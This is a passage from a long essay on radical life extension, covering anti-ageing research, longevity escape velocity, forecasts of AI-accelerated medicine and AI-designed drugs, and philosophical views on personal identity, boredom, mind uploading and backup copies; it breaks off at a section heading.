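But the records can't show whether a treatment aimed at ageing itself would work, because nobody in them received one. William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing, makes this point in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024). He accepts that medicine didn't slow ageing between 1990 and 2019, but adds that nobody had put any strategy for doing so into practice. He worries that people will read the *Nature Aging* paper as proof that such research is hopeless and stop funding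 it. The paper makes an exception for treatments that slow biological ageing, and Andrade and colleagues acknowledge that a medical breakthrough could overturn their forecasts.

Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of such a breakthrough by 2060 has little reason to change that estimate on learning that gains slowed after 1990, because we would expect the slowdown whether or not a breakthrough was coming. Laboratory evidence is more relevant to the estimate.

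### Slowing ageing and repairing its damage

A treatment could slow ageing or repair damage that has already built up. The biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey argued in *Escape Velocity* (2004) that other researchers had focused too much on slowing ageing and too little on repair. He divided the damage into seven kinds of molecular and cellular change and proposed therapies for each.

The difference between slowing ageing and repairing its damage matters most to older people, who would gain very little from slowing alone, even if it worked well. Under the formula for American men, a drug that halved the speed at which the death rate climbs would give a man about 34 more years if he started treatment at 30, about 11 at 60, and fewer than 3 at 80. If a one-off repair instead gave the 80-year-old the body of a 60-year-old and he then aged normally, he would gain about 13 years.

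Most of the animal evidence is about slowing ageing. Mair reports that feeding mice 20% or 30% fewer calories lengthens their lives and delays cancer and heart disease. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* describes an early discovery that silencing one gene could nearly double a worm's lifespan. Rapamycin, a drug that doctors give to transplant patients, also lengthens the lives of mice. In a 2009 experiment, David Harrison and colleagues started mice on it at 600 days old, which is late in a mouse's life. The age at which 90% of the mice had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males.

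De Grey expected calorie restriction to extend life by a smaller percentage in long-lived species, so humans might not gain much more time than mice do. He argued that animals evolved to age more slowly when food is scarce so that they can outlast a famine, and famines are no longer for long-lived species than for short-lived ones. If he is right, drugs that imitate calorie restriction will do little to extend human life.

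Blagosklonny (2021) is more hopeful, arguing in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that treatments such as rapamycin postpone many age-related diseases at once, whereas doctors still treat them one at a time. But nobody has shown that rapamycin makes people live longer. In PEARL, a placebo-controlled trial published in 2025, healthy older adults took low doses for 48 weeks and showed no significant change in the fat around their internal organs, the trial's main measure.

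Partial reprogramming is the closest thing to general repair that has reached patients. Cells carry chemical marks that help determine which genes are active, and these marks change with age. Scientists can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell by switching on a few genes. Partial reprogramming stops this process early, so that a nerve cell, for example, becomes more youthful but remains a nerve cell. In a 2024 experiment, Carolina Cano Macip and colleagues reported that the treatment increased the median remaining life of 124-week-old mice by 109%. This came to about ten weeks because the mice were already so old.

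In June 2026, Life Biosciences (2026) announced that it had treated the first participant in a trial of ER-100, a therapy of this kind. ER-100 uses the genes OCT4, SOX2 and KLF4 to treat glaucoma and another disease that damages the nerve cells connecting the eye to the brain. Longevity.Technology's *FDA clears first human trial of epigenetic reprogramming therapy* describes the trial as the first of partial reprogramming in humans. It is a phase 1 trial, so it mainly tests safety, though the company will also measure eyesight.

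Success would be important because it would show that doctors can safely make some human cells work as if they were younger. Treating a whole body would still be much harder. The eye is small and fairly self-contained, while a whole-body treatment has to reach trillions of cells of many kinds without turning any of them cancerous. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by an expert in cancer cell biology, doubts that anyone can do this without serious side effects.

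### Longevity escape velocity

You could live a very long time without a complete cure for ageing, as long as treatments improved faster than you deteriorated. De Grey called the required pace "actuarial escape velocity", and most people now call it longevity escape velocity.

It works like this:

1. Each year you get older, and your death rate rises by about 9%.
2. Meanwhile, medicine improves and lowers the death rate at every age. If it falls by 2% a year, yours still rises by nearly 7%.
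3. If it falls by about 8% a year, the two effects cancel out and your death rate stays the same.
4. If it falls by 10% a year, your death rate drops by about 2% a year. You can then expect to have more years left each birthday than you did on the last one.

De Grey imagined this happening in jumps, so no single therapy would have to keep anyone alive for 1,000 years. If the first repair therapies lengthened healthy life by 30%, the people who got them would have about 20 more years. Scientists could use that time to develop better therapies, which would add another 30%, and so on.

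Whether you benefit depends on your age when the therapies arrive. The table applies the formula for American men to three people. It assumes that death rates follow their present pattern until the therapies arrive, then fall by 10% a year at every age. Each figure is the chance of still being alive 100 years after the decline begins.

| Age today | Therapies start now | Start in 20 years | Start in 40 years |
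|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| 60 | 67% | 6.5% | almost 0 |
| 80 | 11% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

In the middle column, the 60-year-old has a 61% chance of living to see the therapies. But he would be 80 by then, with a death rate of 5.2%, and a 2% annual fall in that rate is too slow to save most people in his position. The 30-year-old would be 50, with a death rate of 0.4%, and could easily survive until later improvements arrive. A few years' difference in age can therefore separate people who die a little later than their parents from people who live for centuries. De Grey estimated that the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only 5–10 years younger than the first to reach 150.

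An early drug that only slows ageing could help someone live until better ones arrive. Such a drug would also affect how long people could wait for superintelligence.

The weak point in de Grey's argument is the assumption that progress never slows. If death rates fell by 10% a year for a century, they would end up about 38,000 times lower at every age. The economists he was criticising hadn't considered falls of more than 2% a year. Later therapies would also have to deal with damage that doctors have never seen, because nobody has lived long enough to develop it. De Grey answered that researchers could keep refining the same seven kinds of repair without conceptual breakthroughs, and would learn to anticipate new problems. That may be true, but he had no working example of even the first round of therapies.

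His own timetable is a reason for caution. He thought that with about $100 million a year, researchers would probably be able within ten years to triple the remaining lifespan of mice that had already lived two-thirds of a normal one. Ten years later nobody had done it, but the field hadn't received that much money for the purpose, so the forecast never had a fair test. For humans, he said effective therapies were probably at least 25 years away and might take 100.

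### Forecasts of what AI will do

Today's expectations of radical life extension rest much more on AI than de Grey's did. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicts that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He thinks this could double the human lifespan to about 150, and that people who live that long might then reach escape velocity.

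Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told the American programme *60 Minutes* in 2025 that AI might help cure all disease, perhaps within about a decade. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people who look after their health to reach escape velocity in the early 2030s.

All three stand to gain if people believe them. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which sells AI models. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a company that uses AI to design drugs. Kurzweil has worked for Google and sold longevity supplements. These financial interests are a reason to examine their arguments instead of relying on their reputations, but they don't make the forecasts wrong, and all three men may know more about AI than most of their critics.

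Amodei says that doubling the lifespan would be on trend, since life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. But much of that increase came from preventing child deaths, which can't be repeated in countries where nearly every child already survives. If life expectancy kept rising by three months a year, another century would add only 25 years. Reaching 150 in the compressed century would require a treatment for ageing itself, which the last century didn't produce. The forecast therefore depends on Amodei's other reasons to expect such a treatment, including drugs that already lengthen the lives of rodents.

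"Curing all disease" is also ambiguous. If it means curing each illness that doctors now diagnose, the death-rate calculation applies, and preventing 90% of deaths adds about 27 years of life. If it also means curing the underlying changes that make 80-year-olds vulnerable to so many illnesses, it amounts to stopping ageing.

### How drugs designed with AI have done so far

Developing a new drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to Bilodeau (2026) in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, so there is plenty of room for improvement. Companies already use AI to choose which protein a drug should act on, design the molecule, or predict how it will behave.

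By October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hadn't fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, as the closest to approval. In two large trials, 69–71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo. In another trial, it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, compared with 14% for a rival pill that acts on the same protein. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) puts the FDA's decision in mid-March 2027.

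It isn't clear that zasocitinib should count as an AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulations, and targeted a protein that scientists already knew about. The company's head of research says he wouldn't call it the first AI drug.

Rentosertib has a better claim, because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to pick the target as well as to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In an early trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but small trials often give results that larger ones don't confirm. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had dosed the first patient in a phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The trial will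 involve about 320 people in China, and the main results are due around October 2029.

Verge Genomics also used AI to find a treatment for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the treatment didn't get past an early trial. Bilodeau reports that AI drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1 but may not keep that advantage later. The later phases eliminate most drugs. According to FDA figures cited by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25–30% pass phase 3. Multiplying these rates gives about 6% that pass all three. If AI raised the phase 1 rate to 90% and changed nothing else, the total would rise only to about 8%.

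None of these drugs treats ageing, and a good psoriasis pill is little evidence about whether anyone can live to 1,000. The results also lag behind the technology. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, so its trials are evidence about the methods of that time. Nobody will have comparable results for molecules designed with 2026 models until about the early 2030s, unless trials get faster. The clinical record so far is a reason to doubt that AI has already transformed medicine, but it is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

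### What could hold AI medicine back

Sceptics think that even a very capable AI would have to wait to see how a treatment affects the body. An AI can propose a molecule in an afternoon, but it takes a year to find out what a year of treatment does to someone. Phase 3 trials usually last one to four years, and trials of ageing could take much longer. If a treatment were tested on 10,000 Americans aged 30, about 13 of them would die in the first year with or without it. Ten years later, an untreated group would be losing about 22 people a year, and a group that had stopped ageing completely would still be losing 13. Researchers would need a very large trial and probably a decade or more to be sure of the difference.

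Repair would be much faster to test. Among 10,000 men aged 80, about 520 die each year, so a therapy that gave them the death rate of 60-year-olds would prevent more than 400 deaths in the first year. Amodei says trials in general are slow largely because most drugs have small effects that are hard to measure. The Covid vaccines had large effects and went from design to public use in under a year. Scientists might also be able to use tests of "biological age" instead of waiting for deaths, but they would first have to show that people whose test results improve live longer, which would also take time.

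The complexity of the body is harder to assess. If ageing is driven by a few processes that control many others, as believers in reprogramming hope, an AI might need only a few discoveries. If it consists of thousands of separate faults, each treatment may cause new problems elsewhere. More intelligence helps in both cases, but in the second the AI would need far more experiments on living people. The worms with one silenced gene fit the first picture fairly well. No drug is known to slow human ageing, which either fits the second picture or reflects how little anyone has tried.

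De Grey feared that rejuvenation therapies might at first be as hard to get as AIDS drugs were in 2004, and that this would lead to violence. People who got them late would get improved versions, but only if they lived long enough. By the formula for American men, a 60-year-old who has to wait 20 years has a 39% chance of dying first, and an 80-year-old has a 94% chance.

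## Thought experiments about gradual change over a very long life

Suppose the treatments arrive in time and your body is still healthy in the year 3026. By then you may have forgotten everyone you know today, changed your mind about most things and dropped every ambition you now have. The person alive then will have your body, but it isn't obvious that you should care about them as you care about yourself. If you shouldn't, most of a 1,400-year life would be worth little to you now.

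You seem to have reason for special concern about one future person because that person will be you, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) describes this usual view that self-interested concern follows identity. But many philosophers think the person in 3026 could be you and still lack the relation to you that gives you reason to care about them as you care about yourself. They call this relation "what matters in survival."

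### Methuselah

In the Bible, Methuselah lives for 969 years. In 1976 the philosopher David Lewis imagined that Methuselah could remember only the last 137 years of his life. At 500 he would remember being 400, but nothing from when he was 300.

David Lewis thought of a person as a series of stages, which are brief slices of a life. In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983), he compares persons with trains. A train can be any length, because its carriages can be joined either directly or through other carriages. His rule for persons is stricter. Every stage must have psychological ties to every other stage, so a person can't last longer than those ties do.

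It follows that many people live in Methuselah's body, each for 137 years. One lasts from his birth to the age of 137, another from 1 to 138, and so on. There are 833 of them even if you count only those who begin at his birth or on one of his birthdays. They overlap, so at any moment many people share his body and his thoughts.

David Lewis suggested that we could still speak of one Methuselah at any moment by counting stages instead of persons. Campbell (2001) argues in *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* that this doesn't rescue the theory, which he finds highly implausible. He notes that on the standard psychological theory, a future person can be you without having any direct tie to you.

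You can agree with Campbell that Methuselah is one man and still find the case troubling. At 100 he has good reason to plan for 150, but it is much less clear why he should make sacrifices for himself at 800, when he will remember nothing about his life at 100 and want none of the same things.

### Connectedness and continuity

Derek Parfit had already named the two relations involved. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait, and it comes in degrees. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of such links. If at 100 you remember today, at 200 you remember being 100, and at 300 you remember being 200, then at 300 you are psychologically continuous with your present self, even if you no longer remember anything about your present life.

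Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, imagined beings with everlasting bodies whose memories, plans and characters last only for a limited time. They could call themselves immortal, since an unbroken chain of psychological connections runs through each life. But if one of them said "I once lived by the sea", listeners couldn't assume that the speaker remembered it or had been at all like their present self. Parfit proposed that they say "an earlier self" instead of "I" when the connections have become weak. He thought the speaker could choose where one self ends and another begins.

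Parfit suggested that connectedness matters more than continuity, but admitted that he hadn't argued enough for this in the case of people like us. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he gave both a role. Gustafsson and Kosonen remark that Parfit and David Lewis both waver over which to emphasise. The choice makes little difference for an ordinary lifespan, because most adults keep some direct connections until old age. Over a thousand years those connections might all be lost, and you could then have a full stake in your future or none, depending on which relation matters.

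In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit defended caring less about a distant future when fewer of your present hopes, plans, loves and ideals will survive into it. He distinguished this from pure time preference, which is caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. He argued that if what matters in survival comes in degrees, it can't be irrational to care less about a future that contains less of it.

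Parfit's claim was about what is best from your present point of view. He did not conclude that a distant benefit is less in your self-interest, which by definition gives equal weight to every part of your life. So a benefit in 3026 could count fully towards how well your whole life goes while giving you little reason to make sacrifices for it today.

### Interests that depend on the strength of the ties

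Jeff McMahan used a similar idea to explain how bad death is for different individuals. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he held that your present interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how closely you are connected psychologically to yourself at the time you receive it. He called this a time-relative interest. *Stacking time relative interests* (2019) explains that, on this view, death doesn't harm an early embryo, because the embryo has no psychology to connect it with the adult it might become. Death harms a newborn at least slightly, because a newborn has slight psychological connections with its adult self.

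A 30-year-old thinking about the year 3026 may be in much the same position as the newborn. The life ahead could be very long and very good, but on McMahan's account the 30-year-old's present interest in most of it would be weak. If you think death is a terrible loss for a newborn, you have a reason to doubt that account, and also to doubt that weak connections make the later centuries matter so little.

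It is also unclear how a moral theory should add up the interests a person has at different times. At 900 you would care about reaching 950 just as a 30-year-old cares about reaching 80. Your 950th year matters very little if we count only the interests people have today, but it matters as much as any other year if we count all the interests today's people will ever have, provided that the 900-year-old is still you. So a person-affecting view could give great weight to your distant future even if you don't care about it now.

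### Glannon's argument against greatly extended lives

In *Identity, Prudential Concern, and Extended Lives*, the philosopher Walter Glannon (2002) argued against wanting a very long life. He considered genetic treatments that might slow ageing, and claimed that a much longer life would severely weaken the connections between mental states about the past and those about the future. He thought this would undermine both personal identity and our reason to care about our future selves. He also warned that longer lives might reduce everyone's quality of life.

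In *A Response to Walter Glannon* (2002), John Harris described Glannon's central claim as the view that a longer biological life wouldn't give us a correspondingly longer psychological one. Harris was willing to take that risk, and said he would be happy to try a few million years and see how it went.

You can want a long life one stretch at a time. At 30 you want to reach 80, and if you are still healthy at 80, you will want to reach 130. It makes sense to keep living even if you never care about reaching 1,000. This is a good reason to accept life-extending treatment, but it doesn't show that you now have much at stake in what happens in the year 3026.

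Glannon's premises about identity also don't fully support his conclusion. Weak connections make later years worth less to you now, but they don't make those years bad. Dying at 80 would end every connection at once. If a treatment gave you another 50 years with strong connections and then 1,300 with weak ones, you would still be better off with it, unless it had some other drawback.

*What sort of person could have a radically extended lifespan?* (2018) notes that the argument assumes a psychological theory of identity. In *Life-extending Enhancements and the Narrative Approach to Personal Identity*, Sauchelli (2018) argues that two narrative theories give good reasons to reject the argument. On a narrative theory, your identity depends on a story that makes sense of your whole life. A thousand-year life might have such a story even if the person living it had forgotten the first few centuries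 and had to read about them.

Other philosophers would distinguish a person's life story from their survival. The book chapter *Personal identity theory* separates narrative identity from numerical identity, or being literally the same individual. *Enhancement and Identity* accepts as defensible the claim that a change in how you think of yourself doesn't affect whether you survive. If that is right, Glannon may have shown only that your present self-image wouldn't last for a thousand years.

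### The same brain or the same stream of consciousness

Some philosophers, including Thomas Nagel and Peter Unger, think that what matters in survival is having the same brain, or enough of it. On this view, forgetting your present life would be sad but wouldn't reduce your stake in the future. If your brain were still alive in 3026, you would have as much reason to care about the person who had it as you have to care about yourself next year. Greene argues in *Value in Very Long Lives* (2017) that theories based on bodily continuity allow any amount of psychological change, so the main question is how long the body can last.

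Suppose you learn that you will be in terrible pain at 95, after dementia has destroyed your memories and changed your character. You would probably still dread the pain as your own, rather than just feel sorry as you might for a stranger. This supports the view that something other than memory and character matters. Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest that brains seem important only because, so far, nobody's mind has continued without one. Your dread might then be a habit from living in a world where brain and mind always go together.

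Keeping a brain healthy for a thousand years might also require doctors to replace many of its cells. If survival requires the original cells, the treatment could slowly destroy the person it was meant to save. But if gradual replacement is harmless, then on the brain view you still have a full stake in all 1,400 years.

In *Introduction: Utilitarianism and Interests*, McMahan bases self-interested concern on the continued working of the brain areas that produce consciousness, so a perfect replica of you would not be enough. But your time-relative interest also depends on how strong your psychological connections to your future self are, so you could have only a weak interest in the distant future even if you kept the same brain.

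On another view, your stake in the future depends on whether your stream of consciousness continues. Gustafsson and Kosonen describe this stream as an overlapping chain of experiences that flow together, the way you hear one note flow into the next when you listen to music. You don't need to remember the beginning of the stream to be part of it now, so forgetting doesn't weaken your stake. Defenders of this view must explain why dreamless sleep doesn't end the stream, because otherwise you would have no stake even in tomorrow. Gustafsson has argued that the same stream can resume when you wake.

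### How much is a long life worth if the ties weaken?

If the strength of the connections does matter, we need a way to calculate it over many years. Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest multiplying the links in the chain. Suppose you keep a fraction *w* of your psychology from each year to the next. Your tie to yourself in two years is *w* × *w*, and your tie to yourself in *n* years is *w* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *w*ⁿ. A year of life then counts for you now in proportion to that tie. If you lived forever, and every year was equally good, the total would be:

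*S* = *w* + *w*² + *w*³ + … = *w*/(1 − *w*)

This is because multiplying *S* by *w* gives the same series without its first term, so *S* − *wS* = *w*, and *S* = *w*/(1 − *w*). When *w* is 99%, *S* is 0.99/0.01, or 99. An endless life would be worth no more to you now than 99 years with your psychology fully intact.

You might also die before you reach a given year. With an annual death rate of 0.07%, you multiply by 0.9993 for each year as well as by *w*. When *w* is 99%, the combined factor is 0.98931, and the total is 0.98931/0.01069, or about 92.5. The table compares this total with the one for an ordinary life that has 50 years left. All totals are in present-weighted years, meaning years multiplied by the strength of your tie to them.

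| Psychology kept each year | Weight of a year a century from now | Endless life | Life without ageing, 0.07% death rate | Ordinary life, 50 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | no limit | about 1,400 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 999 | 587 | 49 |
| 99% | 37% | 99 | 92.5 | 39 |
| 97% | 5% | 32 | 31.6 | 25 |

The value of stopping ageing depends heavily on small differences in how much of your psychology you keep each year. Stopping ageing multiplies the value of your remaining life by nearly 30 if your psychology doesn't change, by 12 if you keep 99.9% of it each year, and by only 2.4 if you keep 99%. At 97%, you gain about six years.

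Gustafsson and Kosonen acknowledge that, on this approach, anti-ageing might not support even weak prudential longtermism. With a death rate of 0.07%, you would have to keep more than about 99.4% of your psychology each year for most of the value to lie over a century away, even if the treatment were certain to work. If you keep 99.9%, the treatment needs about an 11% chance of working, compared with 4% if psychological ties don't weaken. For strong prudential longtermism, they calculate that you would have to keep 99.9999% a year, even with no risk of death.

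The weakening of your ties to your present self also affects which kinds of progress would benefit you most. If you keep 99% of those ties each year, removing every remaining risk of death would add only 6.5 present-weighted years (years weighted by how much of the ties remains). Improving your memory and stability of character until you kept 99.9% each year would add almost 500.

Nobody knows what the right percentage is, and a constant percentage may be the wrong model. To keep the calculation simple, Gustafsson and Kosonen assume that each year's self is directly linked only to the selves of the years next to it. But people keep some memories and traits for decades, and we tend to forget events quickly at first and then more slowly. Their full rule uses the strongest available chain, and one direct link can be stronger than a long chain of yearly ones. If 30% of your psychology never changed,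 no future year could have a weight below 30%, and a life expectancy of 1,400 years would be worth at least 420 present-weighted years.

The total might keep growing without limit as you lived longer, though very slowly. Suppose your tie fell to a half after 50 years, a third after 100, a quarter after 150, and so on. A thousand years would then be worth about 150, and ten thousand about 265.

Gustafsson and Kosonen give a reason to expect a lot of forgetting. At 500, you would want your 501-year-old self to remember you, because you care about your own future. But you might see little point in using limited memory to keep memories of your life at 30. They are discussing minds on computers, but the human brain's capacity is limited too.

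Some changes are improvements. Parfit observed that many people welcome treatments that change their characters and desires, and that only the very self-satisfied would think of this as death. If you become more patient over the next century, you will be less like your present self, but you may care about that future self just as much. Counting only what stays the same would not distinguish this change from losing a memory.

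Life might also get better fast enough to make up for the weakening ties. If the ties keep 99% of their strength each year, your well-being would have to rise by about 1% a year. After a thousand years, each year would have to be about 23,000 times as good as one now, which is hard to imagine for someone who still has a human brain.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects to all discounting of this kind. He assumes that you should always have the same attitude to well-being that is the same distance in the future. Gustafsson and Kosonen reply with a case in which you know on Monday that you will lose many memories on Thursday. On Monday you would care a good deal about your well-being on Wednesday, but on Wednesday you would care less about Friday, although both are two days ahead. This seems reasonable if memories matter. Someone who thinks that only the brain or the stream of consciousness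 matters would care equally in both cases.

### The Makropulos argument

You might keep your character as it is to protect your stake in the future, but the philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that this would eventually make life unbearable. His example was Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a Karel Čapek play, who has become bored with life by the age of 342.

Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. A conditional desire, such as wanting a dentist to fix your tooth, is one you have only on the assumption that you will go on living. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a book or see your children grow up, gives you a reason to go on living. He thought that a long enough life would use up a person's categorical desires.

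According to Greene, the argument works like this:

1. A very long life is worth wanting only if you are the one who lives it, and Williams thought that this required a constant character.
2. A person with a constant character can find only a limited range of experiences worthwhile.
3. Someone who lives long enough will have had all of them, and will become bored.
4. If your character changes enough to avoid boredom, the later life no longer has the right connection to the aims that make you want to survive now.

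The argument applies to any life long enough for a person to run out of worthwhile experiences, even a finite one. If Elina Makropulos is a realistic example, that could happen well before 1,400 years.

John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures don't run out. You may want to climb a particular mountain only once, but you can enjoy good food and music again and again if you leave enough time in between. Greene adds that people differ in how easily they get bored. He imagines someone who is happy to take a walk at dawn, work in the garden and drink a glass of wine at sunset every day. Such a person might have a fixed character and never get bored.

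Nagel said he couldn't imagine becoming bored with life, and wondered whether Williams was just more easily bored than he was. The philosopher Larry Temkin complained that he had listened to his favourite rock music so often that he no longer enjoyed it much. Gustafsson and Kosonen advise him to try new music. Temkin admitted that his views on very long lives were speculative, as are everyone else's, since nobody has lived for even 150 years.

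Greene also replies, more generally, that boredom depends on the state of the brain. Doctors already treat depression by changing the brain without turning the patient into someone else, so a civilisation that could stop ageing might be able to treat chronic boredom too. He adds that an experience feels repetitive only if you remember having it before. With an ordinary human memory, you could revisit a restaurant after 300 years and enjoy it as if for the first time.

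Forgetting may cure boredom, but it also weakens your ties to your future self. If survival depends on direct memory, you would be avoiding boredom by gradually ceasing to exist. Greene replies that most psychological theories also count character and other links, so you could keep the same tastes and values while your memories fade. This reply works best for someone like his gardener, who can keep the same character without getting bored. Someone who needs constant novelty may have to change much more, and would then have less at stake now in the centuries that follow.

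Even if Williams is right about boredom, someone who becomes permanently bored at 500 has already had several hundred good years. Life extension without ageing doesn't force anyone to live forever. The Makropulos argument therefore gives us a reason to think there is a limit to how long a life can stay good, but not to expect that limit to be close to 80 years.

### The size of the stake on each view

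The table assumes that treatment is certain to work, that the death rate is 0.07% a year, and that boredom doesn't make later years worse. McMahan requires the same brain, but a biologically extended life meets that requirement, so it doesn't change the figures for weakening ties. The row for direct ties uses the 137-year limit from the Methuselah case and counts every year within it in full.

| What matters in survival | Weight of a year lived 1,000 years from now | Expected years that count for you now | Share more than a century away |
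|---|---|---|---|
| The same living brain | 100% | about 1,400 | 93% |
| The same stream of consciousness | 100% | about 1,400 | 93% |
| Psychological continuity, if any unbroken chain counts fully | 100% | about 1,400 | 93% |
| Psychological continuity that weakens by 0.1% a year | 37% | 587 | 84% |
| Psychological continuity that weakens by 1% a year | 0.004% | 92.5 | 34% |
| Direct psychological ties that end after 137 years | 0% | 131 | 26% |

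## Thought experiments about uploads and copies

Stopping ageing would give people about 1,400 years on average, because accidents and infections would still kill them. Versions of the argument with longer lifespans assume uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it as a computer simulation. Bostrom thinks that uploads with regular backups could live vastly longer, but he leaves them out of the 1,400-year figure and his argument doesn't rely on them. Uploading is necessary for the strong form of prudential longtermism, which holds that your far future is worth 10,000 times as much as your next century.

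Running a simulation of you faster than a brain would greatly increase your total stake in the future. But a constant speed-up multiplies the subjective years in this century and later ones by the same factor, so it wouldn't make the far future a larger share of the total. Copying could do more, because copies can protect you from accidents and live many lives at once.

### Backups

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, calculate how much safety copies could provide. Suppose each copy has a yearly chance *p* of being destroyed, each copy's risk is independent of the others, and you quickly replace any lost copies. With *N* copies, the chance of losing them all in one year is *p*ᴺ. If *p* is 0.07%, life expectancy is 1,400 years with one copy, about 2 million with two and about 3 billion with three.

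Any fixed number of copies will eventually all be lost, but Sandberg and Armstrong prove that you can have a real chance of surviving forever if the number grows very slowly, with the logarithm of time. Suppose you have one copy for the first nine years, two until year 99, three until year 999, and so on. If *p*, the chance of losing a given copy in a year, is 0.07%, the chance of ever losing them all is only about 0.6%, and nearly all of that risk falls in the first nine years.

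In practice, some dangers threaten every copy. The system that replaces lost copies might fail, or a war might destroy all the computers. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shared risks to matter far more than several copies failing at once by chance. If the risk of human extinction stayed at 0.18% a year and extinction destroyed every copy, your life expectancy would be about 550 years however many copies you had. Gustafsson and Kosonen mention that you could keep one copy on Earth and another on Mars. That would help against an asteroid, but probably not against a hostile superintelligence.

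It also matters when you made the backup. Suppose you have a scan in January, you die in June, and someone then runs the scan. The restored person remembers nothing after January. Gustafsson and Kosonen think that what matters in survival runs forward in time, so this person continues you as you were in January, but not as you were in June. Frequent scans make this problem very small. If you are scanned every night and your death rate is 0.07% a year, the chance that you die today before the scan is about two in a million.

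### Would a simulation be conscious?

If a simulation of you felt nothing, its existence would probably be worth nothing to you, even if it behaved exactly as you do. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) points out that we have no instrument for detecting consciousness and no agreed theory of why brains have it. Some philosophers think only living things can be conscious. Functionalists think a computer could be conscious if its parts interacted in the same way as a brain's.

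Chalmers defends functionalism by imagining that tiny machines replace your neurons one at a time until your whole brain is artificial. Each machine learns how a neuron responds to its neighbours, then replaces it. Throughout the process, you behave exactly as before and keep telling people that you are conscious.

If you were no longer conscious by then, your consciousness must have vanished suddenly or faded gradually. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that replacing one neuron, or a tiny part of one, could end a rich conscious life. If your consciousness faded, at some stage you would, for example, see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that your colour vision was normal. He finds this implausible too, and concludes that you would most likely remain fully conscious.

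The argument from gradually replacing neurons is good but not decisive. With perfect replacements, you would say the same things whatever happened to your experience, so your reports wouldn't be evidence. Someone who thinks consciousness is biological could accept that people with half-artificial brains would be badly wrong about their own minds. The argument also assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does, and early uploads might be much cruder.

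### Would it matter to you as your own future?

A simulation of you might be conscious and still not be you. Chalmers asks you to imagine a twin who is identical to you, molecule for molecule. If someone kills you and spares the twin, you are still dead. He then imagines that a machine scans a man called Dave without harming him and creates a digital version, DigiDave. The man who was scanned still seems to be Dave, so DigiDave isn't. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the original body is alive, it is hard to see how killing that body could turn DigiDave into Dave.

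One reply is that you continue as whichever later being is most closely related to you. DigiDave would then be Dave only if the original body died. This makes your survival depend on what happens to somebody else, which many people find hard to accept. Chalmers leans towards thinking that you would survive an upload that destroyed your brain, but he says he would hesitate before having one.

Gustafsson and Kosonen avoid some of this difficulty by asking what matters in survival instead of who is identical to whom. The main views give different answers:

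- **Psychological continuity:** An upload has your memories, plans and character, so you have a stake in its future. This assumes that these links still count when a computer maintains them instead of your brain.
- **The stream of consciousness:** Scanning your brain and starting a simulation elsewhere would probably begin a new stream. The philosopher Barry Dainton suggests that replacing your brain bit by bit could keep the original stream going.
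- **The same brain:** Uploading leaves you with no stake at all, whether it happens slowly or quickly, because none of your original brain remains.

Many people trust gradual replacement more than scanning and copying. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2015) rejects this preference. A gradual replacement could take ten years, one year or one second. If the slowest version saves you and the fastest kills you, there should be some relevant difference between them. Someone who cares about the stream of consciousness can point to whether experience continues without a break, but someone who cares only about memories and character has no obvious reason to prefer the slow version.

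Gustafsson and Kosonen also describe biological uploading, which uses a scan to build a new living body and so avoids the doubt about whether computers can be conscious. A surgeon could preserve the stream of consciousness by dividing your brain, putting the halves in two bodies, and adding a replica of the missing half to each. Repeating the operation would produce any number of successors.

Philosophers disagree about these questions. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed. About 44% of those who answered the question on personal identity accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, and 19% towards a biological one. Asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds you from new matter, 35% thought you would survive and 40% thought you would die. A few philosophers reject the search for a relation that matters. Ehring,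 in *What Matters in Survival*, argues that no relation to a future person gives you a basic reason for self-interested concern. If he is right, you have no such reason to care about either your upload or yourself next week.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that uploads are conscious and, if they are, a 50% chance that you have a stake in them. An upload's future is then worth a quarter as much to you as it would be if you were certain of both. That reduction matters a lot for a single life of a few thousand years, but much less if there might be millions of copies.

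### One long simulation or two shorter ones?

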